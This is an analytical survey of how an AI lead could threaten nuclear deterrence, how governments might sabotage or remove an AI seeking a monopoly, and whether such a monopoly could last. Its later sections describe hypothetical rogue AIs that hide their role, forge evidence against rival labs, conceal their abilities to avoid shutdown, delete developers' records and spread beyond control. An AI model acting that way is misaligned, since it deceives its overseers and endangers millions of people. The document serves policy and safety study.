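Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large lead in AI could give a state this power. He lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together and thinks each has been too expensive rather than physically impossible.

| Requirement | Why it has been hard | What Pimpale expects AI to change |
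|---|---|---|
| Stop the victim from launching on warning, before the attacker's warheads land | Satellites and radar detect incoming missiles | Less warning time and less trust in the warning systems |
| Find and destroy every submarine | Submarines are quiet and the ocean is vast | Affordable satellite constellations and better underwater drones |
| Find and destroy every mobile launcher | The trucks move and hide | The same satellites could track them |
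| Destroy every silo | A silo withstands anything but a nearly direct hit | Faster, more accurate missiles |
| Intercept the surviving missiles | An interceptor costs more than a missile | Much cheaper interceptors, many of them in space |
| Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons | Fallout would kill millions | Smaller warheads, with deaths in the tens of thousands |

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side pays to neutralise an additional weapon divided by what the other side pays to build it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the ratio is 10. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and the would-be attacker could afford to build a shield against retaliation.

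Pimpale thinks that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, by doing most of the intellectual work. His illustration requires a factor of 100, from $10 million to $100,000 per interceptor. A factor of ten would only bring the cost ratio to 1, at which neither side has an advantage. Even with $100,000 interceptors, a missile that released ten warheads or convincing decoys could return the ratio to 1, because the defence would need at least ten interceptors.

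Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold cut comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects savings there because many components are expensive mainly to design and test. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation, for example, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. Savings like this make a tenfold cut possible.

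His longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise attack by the United States or China. In peacetime, mobile launchers are usually parked at their bases and most submarines are in port, so the attacker would have to search for only a handful of submarines at sea. The study does not assume superintelligence. It estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare.

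### Objections to the plan

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that any government could be confident enough to try to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Winter-Levy said that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker would have to find every submarine across tens of millions of square miles of ocean at the same moment, while the other side used decoys and jamming to mislead it. Hiding missile trucks can be even cheaper, since a state can cover roads with netting or build dummy launchers.

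Both sides of this debate cite the Cold War. Pimpale writes that in the 1980s the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy tracked them well for a time, but says that its tracking was never good enough for a strike that would destroy the whole arsenal. The Soviet Union eventually made its submarines quieter. The episode suggests that a technological lead can make a rival vulnerable for a time, but that the rival can end that vulnerability.

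AI would help hide nuclear forces as well as find them. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signals and that AI could insert false images into satellite feeds. It predicts that any decisive lead in this contest will be short and hard to recognise at the time.

An attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, and then risk the country's survival on it. Winter-Levy says cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders cannot be rehearsed either, because a test on the real network could look like the start of a war. Fearon describes a disarming strike as a single event with thousands of uncertain steps, and cannot see how even a very advanced AI could estimate its chance of success. Simulations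 would not remove the uncertainty, because they depend on assumptions about secret systems.

Killing the victim's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says its designers meant it to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale says it passed the decision to people in a bunker. He thinks such a handover would give the attacker time to destroy many of the remaining weapons. The delay would help the attacker against silos, whose positions it knows, but not against a submarine it has failed to find.

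Pimpale relies on missile defence to stop any missiles the strike misses. His longer study proposes cheaper interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, which he thinks would cost around $20 billion. Winter-Levy says Americans have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The systems differ, but the gap in cost shows how much Pimpale's plan depends on cheap mass production.

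Space-based interceptors are also limited because only those near the launch site can reach a missile in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* states that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and far fewer if the missiles were faster. Pimpale acknowledges that a submarine firing its missiles in quick succession could use up the interceptors within reach. He considers his system inadequate against an intact arsenal and claims only that it could handle the few dozen warheads left after a successful strike.

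Fearon argues that a state facing a near-perfect missile shield would deliver its weapons in other ways. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans. Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible threat, since nobody has confirmed that it works and it can reach only coasts. But interceptors in space could not stop a bomb already hidden in a city.

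Fearon allows one large exception, which is an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He sees no defence against that. The persuasion experiments described earlier showed far weaker influence than that, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that leaders with their own AI advisers would be harder to manipulate.

### The chance that no warhead gets through

Suppose a country has 400 nuclear warheads and the attacker has a chance p of destroying each one before it is in the air. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

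P(none survives) = p^400

If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, four survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 2 per cent. The attacker would need a chance of about 99.8 per cent for each warhead to have an even chance of destroying them all. Demonstrating that reliability with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,500 tests without a failure.

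If missile defence stops a share q of the survivors, the chance that none lands becomes

P(none lands) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]^400

A missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of the surviving warheads would raise the attacker's chance of not being hit from 2 to 67 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance, the first strike would then need only a 98.3 per cent probability of destroying each warhead. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan feasible.

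However, warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together, so their chances of survival are not independent. The table compares 400 separate warheads with 400 warheads on four submarines. In both cases, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, whether that is a separate warhead or a submarine.

| How the warheads are placed | Share of survivors intercepted | Average number that land | Chance that none lands | Average number if any land |
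|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | None | 4 | 2% | 4 |
| Separately | 90% | 0.4 | 67% | 1 |
| On four submarines | None | 4 | 96% | 100 |
| On four submarines | 90% | 0.4 | 96% | 10 |

Grouping the warheads makes complete success much more likely but failure much worse. It also makes the last row optimistic, because a defence that stops 90 per cent of scattered missiles may do far worse against a hundred warheads arriving together. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it fired 11 at each of four warheads, it would almost certainly stop them all, provided the warheads came without decoys and the interceptors did not share a fault. Against 80 warheads from one submarine, it would stop about 24.

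Better weapons cannot reduce the risk of a mistake that affects the whole plan. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the victim has a working reserve the attacker doesn't know about, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation is at most 95 per cent.

Whether a few surviving warheads would deter an attack is partly a political question. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the most common view among academics is that even 10 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating. The organisation's summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), puts the figure at 5 per cent. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so 5 per cent would be about 30.

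American policy has long followed another view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Pimpale adds that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to accept such losses. But neither view would make a strike attractive to a government that could wait, and American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even when they had a nuclear monopoly.

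### Whether the victim would have time to respond

Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the outcome depends on whether AI progress creates new military advantages faster than other states can adapt. They accept that a takeoff lasting weeks or months could leave nuclear states vulnerable for a time. An AI that found submarines or launchers in data the attacker had already collected would be especially dangerous, because the victim might see no sign of the search.

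Missile defence is much harder to hide. Pimpale expects it to take three to five years to build, with the pace set by factories and rocket launches rather than design work. If the seven-month gap between American and Chinese AI models stayed the same, the follower would reach the leader's current level of AI long before the leader finished its defences. The follower could then use AI to cut its own missile costs, which would move the cost ratio the leader was counting on back towards its old value.

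Pimpale responds that the gap may grow, because governments will guard AI secrets more closely and better AI will speed up AI research. He also thinks the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could devise a new one. His argument is more convincing for software than for satellites and missiles. It is also more convincing against Russia, which has no significant AI industry, than against China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, but that smaller nuclear powers would be much more vulnerable. That does not help a suppressor much, since the countries that are hardest to disarm have the most advanced AI projects.

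A state that feared losing its deterrent might act before it knew whether it would. Pimpale expects it to build more weapons, prepare to launch sooner, or sabotage the leader's AI development. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it could let more people order a launch, or set its weapons to fire automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the order. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed.

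These measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if the leader never intended to strike. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more than its actual capabilities. A suppressor could therefore provoke an attack years before its plan was ready.

### If the attacker is an AI

Almost all of this literature is about states. Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves, and Mueller sets aside the possibility that an AI starts wars independently. The most direct discussion is an exchange in the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. A reader objected that an AI could spread its hardware around and restore destroyed copies from backups. The reader added that it might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per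 cent could rebuild without opposition.

The essay's author agreed that an attacker who tolerates risk, can easily rebuild and cares mostly about the distant future would be willing to strike with a smaller lead. He added that the same could be true of a state, which might take greater risks with its citizens' lives once its economy no longer depended on them.

If a strike on 400 warheads had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 2 per cent chance of destroying them all. The risk of retaliation would deter a government that could not accept the loss of one city. It might not deter an AI that could survive ten nuclear explosions, because the chance of more than ten warheads surviving the strike would be less than 1 per cent.

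Apart from that exchange, there is little evidence, so what follows is mostly inference. An AI has no population to protect, but it needs data centres, electricity and replacement chips. If it ran in 500 large data centres, 30 warheads could directly destroy at most 6 per cent of them, unless some were close together. Attacks on the few factories that make its chips would be a much greater threat, because it could not then replace chips that failed.

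Retaliation against an AI would also be hard to aim. Its copies might run in many countries, including neutral ones and the victim's own. The victim could send police to shut down the copies at home, but it would have little use for nuclear weapons there, except as an emergency measure such as disabling electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion. If the AI attacked from American data centres without permission, China might still blame the United States. The threat of retaliation would then fall on Americans, and their government would have strong reason to find the AI and switch it off. Nuclear weapons might therefore restrain an AI indirectly, by frightening the governments that host it into acting against it.

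An AI acting on its own behalf would also start without missiles, satellites or interceptors. To carry out anything like Pimpale's plan, it would have to gain control of a nuclear state's forces or influence the people who command them. It might instead hide its role and leave two governments to blame each other. But a nuclear war between them could destroy the power grids and factories it relied on and kill many of the engineers who kept them running.

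The reader's argument about rebuilding from 1 per cent depends on machines being able to do that work without people. Until they can, an AI that understood that it still needed people would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war. Even if it wanted to attack later, it would have to wait for robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and its rivals would keep developing AI in the meantime.

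## How governments could act against an AI seeking a monopoly

A government that feared an AI monopoly could act long before anyone threatened its nuclear forces. It could sabotage the project while the AI was still weak, defend itself once the AI had started attacking rivals, or try to remove an AI that had spread around the world. Acting early takes the least force, because the AI still depends on a few data centres and on people who can switch it off. But the evidence of danger is weakest then, so an attack is hardest to justify.

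The government of the country where the AI runs is in the best position to act early. It can order the developer to shut the system down, or tell the power company to cut off the data centre. It may not want to, because the AI could give it an advantage over other countries. Much of the debate is therefore about what rival governments would do.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that a state's bid for sole control of superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could either use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

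The paper describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project.
2. They sabotage it covertly, so that training fails or produces a weaker model.
3. They openly attack its data centres or power supply through computer networks.
4. They strike the data centres physically.
5. They threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They recommend building large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also recommend making the escalation ladder clear to all sides in advance.

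The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state has to act while its rival is still doing research, so it must be able to see the project, recognise when it has become too dangerous, and still have time to stop it. The last condition is

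W > D + C + A

where W is the time between the first sign of a bid for dominance and the point at which sabotage can no longer stop it. D is the time a rival takes to detect the sign, C the time its leaders take to decide, and A the time the attack takes. If detection takes a month and the other two steps take two weeks each, the rival needs a window of more than two months. A takeoff lasting a year could leave time for several attempts, but one lasting six weeks would be over before the first.

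### Whether rivals could see the danger and stop it

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would watch chips and data centres and could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that spies can also learn about a project from its staff and their communications. That is plausible for today's AI companies, which employ thousands of people, but less so for a project with few staff.

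Recognising when a project has become dangerous may be harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about AI that improves AI without human researchers, but AI already writes part of the code at leading developers, so there may be no clear moment when a project crosses that line. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need to draw the line earlier, while they still had time to respond. But ordinary commercial projects would then be more likely to cross it.

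Governments could often attack the wrong project, even with good intelligence. Suppose 2 per cent of large AI projects are secret bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of those but wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. For every 1,000 projects, they would accuse 18 correctly and 98 wrongly. A state that attacked every project they accused would hit the wrong target about five times in six.

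The sabotage also has to work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that sabotage would be as reliable as nuclear retaliation. Bombing Iran's nuclear programme delayed it by less than a year, which supports their doubt. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that attacks on a nuclear power's data centres could escalate. Repeated sabotage might still slow a project enough for governments to negotiate.

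MAIM works differently against an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI might have no public project to cancel, because it could hide its bid for power inside a company's ordinary research. A rival could still sabotage the company's data centres, but threatening the company would not help if the company did not know what its AI was doing. The AI might also forge evidence that other laboratories' projects had become dangerous, and governments following MAIM might then destroy some of its rivals for it.

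### Preventive war over AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states could go to war because they believe superintelligence would be decisive. They start from two assumptions made by supporters of an American race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that states understand this and act to protect their own survival.

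If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. They would have to attack before it was complete, because they would be unable to afterwards. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not risk a full nuclear war over its data centres.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but a project on that scale would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but then the race would be so close that no one could slow down for safety without risking defeat. Stopping espionage would not solve the problem either, because rivals who could no longer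 keep pace by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

An exercise by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues simulated a race to very powerful AI. The states that were behind regularly fought the leader. The result shows that players find the reasoning for fighting persuasive, but they did not risk losing real cities, as governments would.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND also think a preventive attack is unlikely.

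However, Rendall and his co-authors qualify their own doubts. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to turn into war. And a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

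The two papers disagree mainly about what rival governments would believe. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, while Rendall and his co-authors expect it to look harmless. Katzke and Futerman are more likely to be right if the project is a secret military programme, and Rendall and his co-authors if it is a company's work on improving products that millions of people use. If governments did not believe the project was a threat, war would be less likely, but this would also help an AI that needed time to prepare.

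Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to race. They illustrate the choice with a game between two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

The numbers show how good each outcome is for the state choosing the row. (The table in their paper appears to swap the 2 and the 0, since only this version fits their description.) Holding back is best if the rival does too, and racing is best if the rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should hold back when

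10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 11 per cent. A state would therefore need only slight trust in its rival. But the result depends on racing alone being worth only 2, because Katzke and Futerman expect even the winner to face war, loss of control over its AI, or the end of democracy at home. A government that valued winning at 9 would need to be more than 50 per cent confident.

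People and the AI could also come to fear each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a situation in which people suspect that an AI will become more powerful than they are, and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side may then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. So if a government threatened to destroy any AI that became too capable, an AI might hide its abilities or act sooner.

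### Reassuring other states

A leading state could try to prevent such a war by convincing others that it would not use its AI to conquer them. Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust one another on this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could earn some of that trust, and how it could commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI made that easy.

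The task is very hard if everyone knows that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage. A country that keeps a promise today because breaking it would damage its trade and alliances may break it once it no longer needs them. A government that is sincere now may also be replaced by a more aggressive one, or become more aggressive itself as domination comes within reach.

But Patell and Guest point out that a rival would probably be uncertain whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether the United States would use it for conquest. Suppose a rival thinks a preventive attack would surely work, but would harm it a tenth as much as being conquered. It should attack if it thinks the chance of conquest is above 10 per cent. If it puts the three probabilities at 60, 60 and 50 per cent, the overall chance is 18 per cent, so it attacks. If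 reassurance lowers the third probability to 25 per cent, the overall chance falls to 9 per cent, so it doesn't attack. If the rival were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the United States would have to lower the third probability from 50 to below 10 per cent to prevent an attack.

Patell and Guest compare several ways of making a promise believable:

- **Public promises.** Breaking one would damage the country's reputation. American voters might not mind if the victim was an adversary, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought.
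- **Spending money up front.** This does not separate honest states from aggressive ones. An aggressive state gains even more from avoiding an early attack, so it would pay too.
- **Deposits.** The United States could hand over valuable assets and recover them only if it kept its promise. This gives it a direct reason to do so, but the deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination.
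- **Limits on the AI.** Developers could train American AI systems to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty, or prevent them from gaining the most threatening abilities.

Limits on the AI could in theory make conquest impossible, but rivals would have to verify the limits in every model they knew about and check that no secret models existed. Developers also cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them. And because AI systems help build their successors, the limits would have to carry over to each new generation.

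Regular diplomacy is easy to conduct and doesn't prove much by itself, but it lets governments negotiate stronger measures and find out whether others believe them. Patell and Guest think a combination of measures might prevent an attack, particularly if rivals expect to catch up eventually and need reassurance only until then.

Their proposals concern a state that controls its AI. If rivals feared that the AI would escape and pursue its own goals, they would also want evidence that American developers could control it. An AI acting for itself would have even more trouble reassuring rivals, because it would have no record of keeping treaties. People would have to inspect its training and weights to judge whether it meant what it said.

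### Working out who is attacking

If neither deterrence nor reassurance prevented an attack, governments would first have to find out who was responsible. RAND explored this problem in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and most of the others were analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour meetings.

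Participants first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through networks around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

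Participants favoured different responses depending on whom they blamed. The last column of the table adds what could go wrong if they were mistaken.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | Danger if they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as near Taiwan | A war with a country whose help the United States needs |
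| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | Time lost while the AI spreads or China prepares another attack |
| An AI out of control | Work quickly with China to close off networks | Access for the real attacker to American plans and defences |

Participants thought the United States could not carry out these responses together, because it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. An AI seeking a monopoly would therefore benefit if governments blamed one another. It would gain time, and the governments might share less information about the attack. They might even attack each other's data centres, which would remove some of the AI's rivals.

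The AI might not need to forge any evidence. American officials already expect cyberattacks from China, so an attack that used servers there might be enough to convince them that China was responsible. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI, which had the records of its own tests, identified its models as responsible. A government investigating an attack would probably need similar help from AI developers, who could provide it only if the AI had not altered or deleted their records.

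Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems and trace attacks much faster. They also wanted responses that would help no matter who was behind the attack, including better protection for essential services, isolation of suspect data centres, and plans to disable dangerous robots. But they were not sure that the government knew which machines were vulnerable or that it could shut them down. Private companies own most of the machines, and foreign companies made many of the robots. Some participants suggested physical off switches, because an AI that controlled a machine might ignore an electronic command.

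Two-hour discussions can't show what a real government would do. Players in the exercise also learned after a week that an AI was responsible, which resolved their main uncertainty. In a real crisis, leaders might still disagree months later about who or what was responsible, or might already have retaliated.

### The channel between the United States and China

In all four runs of the exercise, participants wanted a private channel to China for discussing an out-of-control AI. They wanted it set up before a crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

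Such a channel could help in the first hours of an attack. Each government could say that it was also under attack, compare evidence and warn the other before taking action that might look hostile. But a government that had launched the attack could use the channel to blame an AI. A government blaming an AI would be more convincing if it shared technical records that the other side could check, though these might reveal secrets about its own AI and networks.

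The channel would also have to keep working. Participants in one run pointed out that an AI as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. It could block messages, alter them or imitate officials. The two governments could guard against this by agreeing in advance on separate equipment, code words or in-person meetings.

The channel does not remove the rivalry that an AI could exploit. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that expects its rival to think this way may hesitate to admit that it has lost control of its own AI, because the rival might use the opportunity to get ahead instead of offering help.

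### Removing an AI that has already spread

The most extreme options are for an AI that has copied itself around the world and threatens governments or human life on a large scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three such options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. Vermeer assumes that the AI can keep running without people to maintain its hardware. If the AI needed people or ran in only a few places, governments could use simpler methods, such as cutting the power to its data centres.

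**Nuclear explosions in space.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power grids. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce this to about 50 volts, and large data centres may protect their equipment well. Without trying it, nobody can be sure how much equipment would survive.

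Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one changes the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse.

The pulses would also destroy much of what people would need to fight the AI, including power and communications. The AI might recover from backups or keep running in shielded robots. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option is probably not viable, since it would work only if the pulses damaged the AI more than its opponents, and if other nuclear powers understood what was happening and did not respond.

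Governments could attempt **a global internet shutdown** to prevent copies of the AI from spreading further and coordinating with one another. One approach targets the system that directs traffic between networks. For this, the United States would need control of nearly all the large companies that run the internet's backbone, many of which are abroad. Another approach targets the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because only twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are American. But stored copies of the address records would keep many services running for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

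Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables that are in use or planned. Closing the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and cutting key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would remain. Vermeer considers a complete shutdown on any useful timescale physically impossible. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet.

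**AI built to fight a hostile AI.** Governments could release what Vermeer calls "digital vermin", a program that spreads from computer to computer and uses up the processing power the hostile AI needs. They could also use a "hunter/killer" AI to find and delete copies of the hostile AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but neither tool exists yet. The limits needed to control a hunter/killer AI reliably might keep it from winning, and without them it might escape control too.

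The defenders could have more computing power, since people could give the hunter whole data centres while the hostile AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines. This advantage would be much smaller against an AI that started inside a leading developer and kept control of that developer's data centres. It would disappear if the hostile AI had already disabled every other capable AI, because governments would have nothing to build a hunter from. In every run of the RAND exercise, some participants wanted plans to keep AI research going during a cyberattack because they expected to need AI for defence.

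A successful hunter would also be dangerous because it could enter computers around the world, find AI systems and remove them, which is much of what a suppressor needs. Whoever controlled it could turn it against ordinary rivals after the emergency, and other governments would have reason to fear this before anyone released it.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the three options, starting with the specialised AI and using nuclear pulses only as a last resort. He doubts that even this would be enough, and considers it essential to prevent an AI from spreading in the first place. He argues that governments should plan together before a crisis, because many local shutdowns coordinated between countries could work better than one drastic act by the United States.

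Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise preparation. They argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however AI develops, and become more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Backup systems for power, water, food and finance would help against a hostile state as well as an AI, so governments could build them without first agreeing on which threat was more likely. These systems would also make an internet shutdown less harmful, and therefore easier for a government to order in time.

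## Whether a monopoly, once won, would last

A suppressor that had stopped every rival it knew of, and survived the response, would still have to keep its position. Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. He notes that wider use of cryptography could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

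Benjamin Ross Hoffman's essay *Paths to singleton* (2016) makes the stronger claim that singletons are always stable, because a singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. But he defines a singleton as one superintelligent agent that controls everything, so it has that ability by definition. Bostrom's definition also assumes the ability, because it includes the power to prevent any threat. A real AI system might close every known rival laboratory without controlling every computer, and then neither definition would guarantee that its monopoly lasted.

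### The argument for lock-in

The fullest case for permanence is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Earlier, Holden Karnofsky had argued, relying partly on informal notes by Riedel, that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He called his own discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*.

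The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the 2022 argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Human rulers lose control of the future because they die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals afterwards. AGI could remove these limits. MacAskill imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants to enforce a constitution indefinitely. If the aim were to suppress rivals, the constitution might need only one rule, that nobody else may build a powerful AI. An AI acting for itself could preserve its own goals the same way.

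The group begins by training an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and then saves the weights. If people later disagreed about what the constitution means, they could ask the saved AGI. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of the US Supreme Court. This step works only if developers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, and if the goal still makes sense in situations nobody foresaw. An AI acting for itself wouldn't depend on developers giving it the intended goal, but its goal would still have to make sense in unforeseen situations.

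Next, the group keeps copies of the weights in several places, so that no single accident can destroy or corrupt them all. If each of three copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of containing a particular error, a majority vote would be wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Repairing the copies regularly would keep errors from accumulating. But this works only if the errors are independent. A mistake in the original goal would be in every copy, so the vote would preserve it.

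The third step is enforcement by military and police AIs and robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. The enforcers' goals might change as they learn on the job, so the group sometimes reloads the original AGI to check that they are still loyal. This assumes that the original can recognise disloyalty in later systems that may be far more capable than it is, and that someone can still remove a system that fails the check.

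Finally, an AI system would not age or need a successor. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. This assumes that the copies would cooperate. Hoffman makes the same assumption when he treats agents with identical goals as a single agent. The assumption is reasonable if every copy wants the same state of the world. But if each copy of Stalin wanted to rule in person, their ambitions would conflict even though their characters were identical.

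Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of the argument in 2022, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". He doubted that an AGI's values would sit in a separate part of its design that stayed the same as the rest developed. Supporters can reply that an AI, unlike a firm's founder, could be restored from a backup, but this helps only as long as the restored AI's judgement remains useful. Although a suppressor that never changed would be the easiest to keep loyal, it would also be the easiest for a hidden rival to overtake.

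### Rivals that escape the first search

A project too weak to threaten the suppressor today may become dangerous later, especially as better algorithms reduce the chips it needs. Hoffman adds that if the fastest path to power is blocked, the next fastest may be harder to detect. Projects that survived a search would tend to be the ones best at hiding, so the suppressor could not assume that its early success rate would continue.

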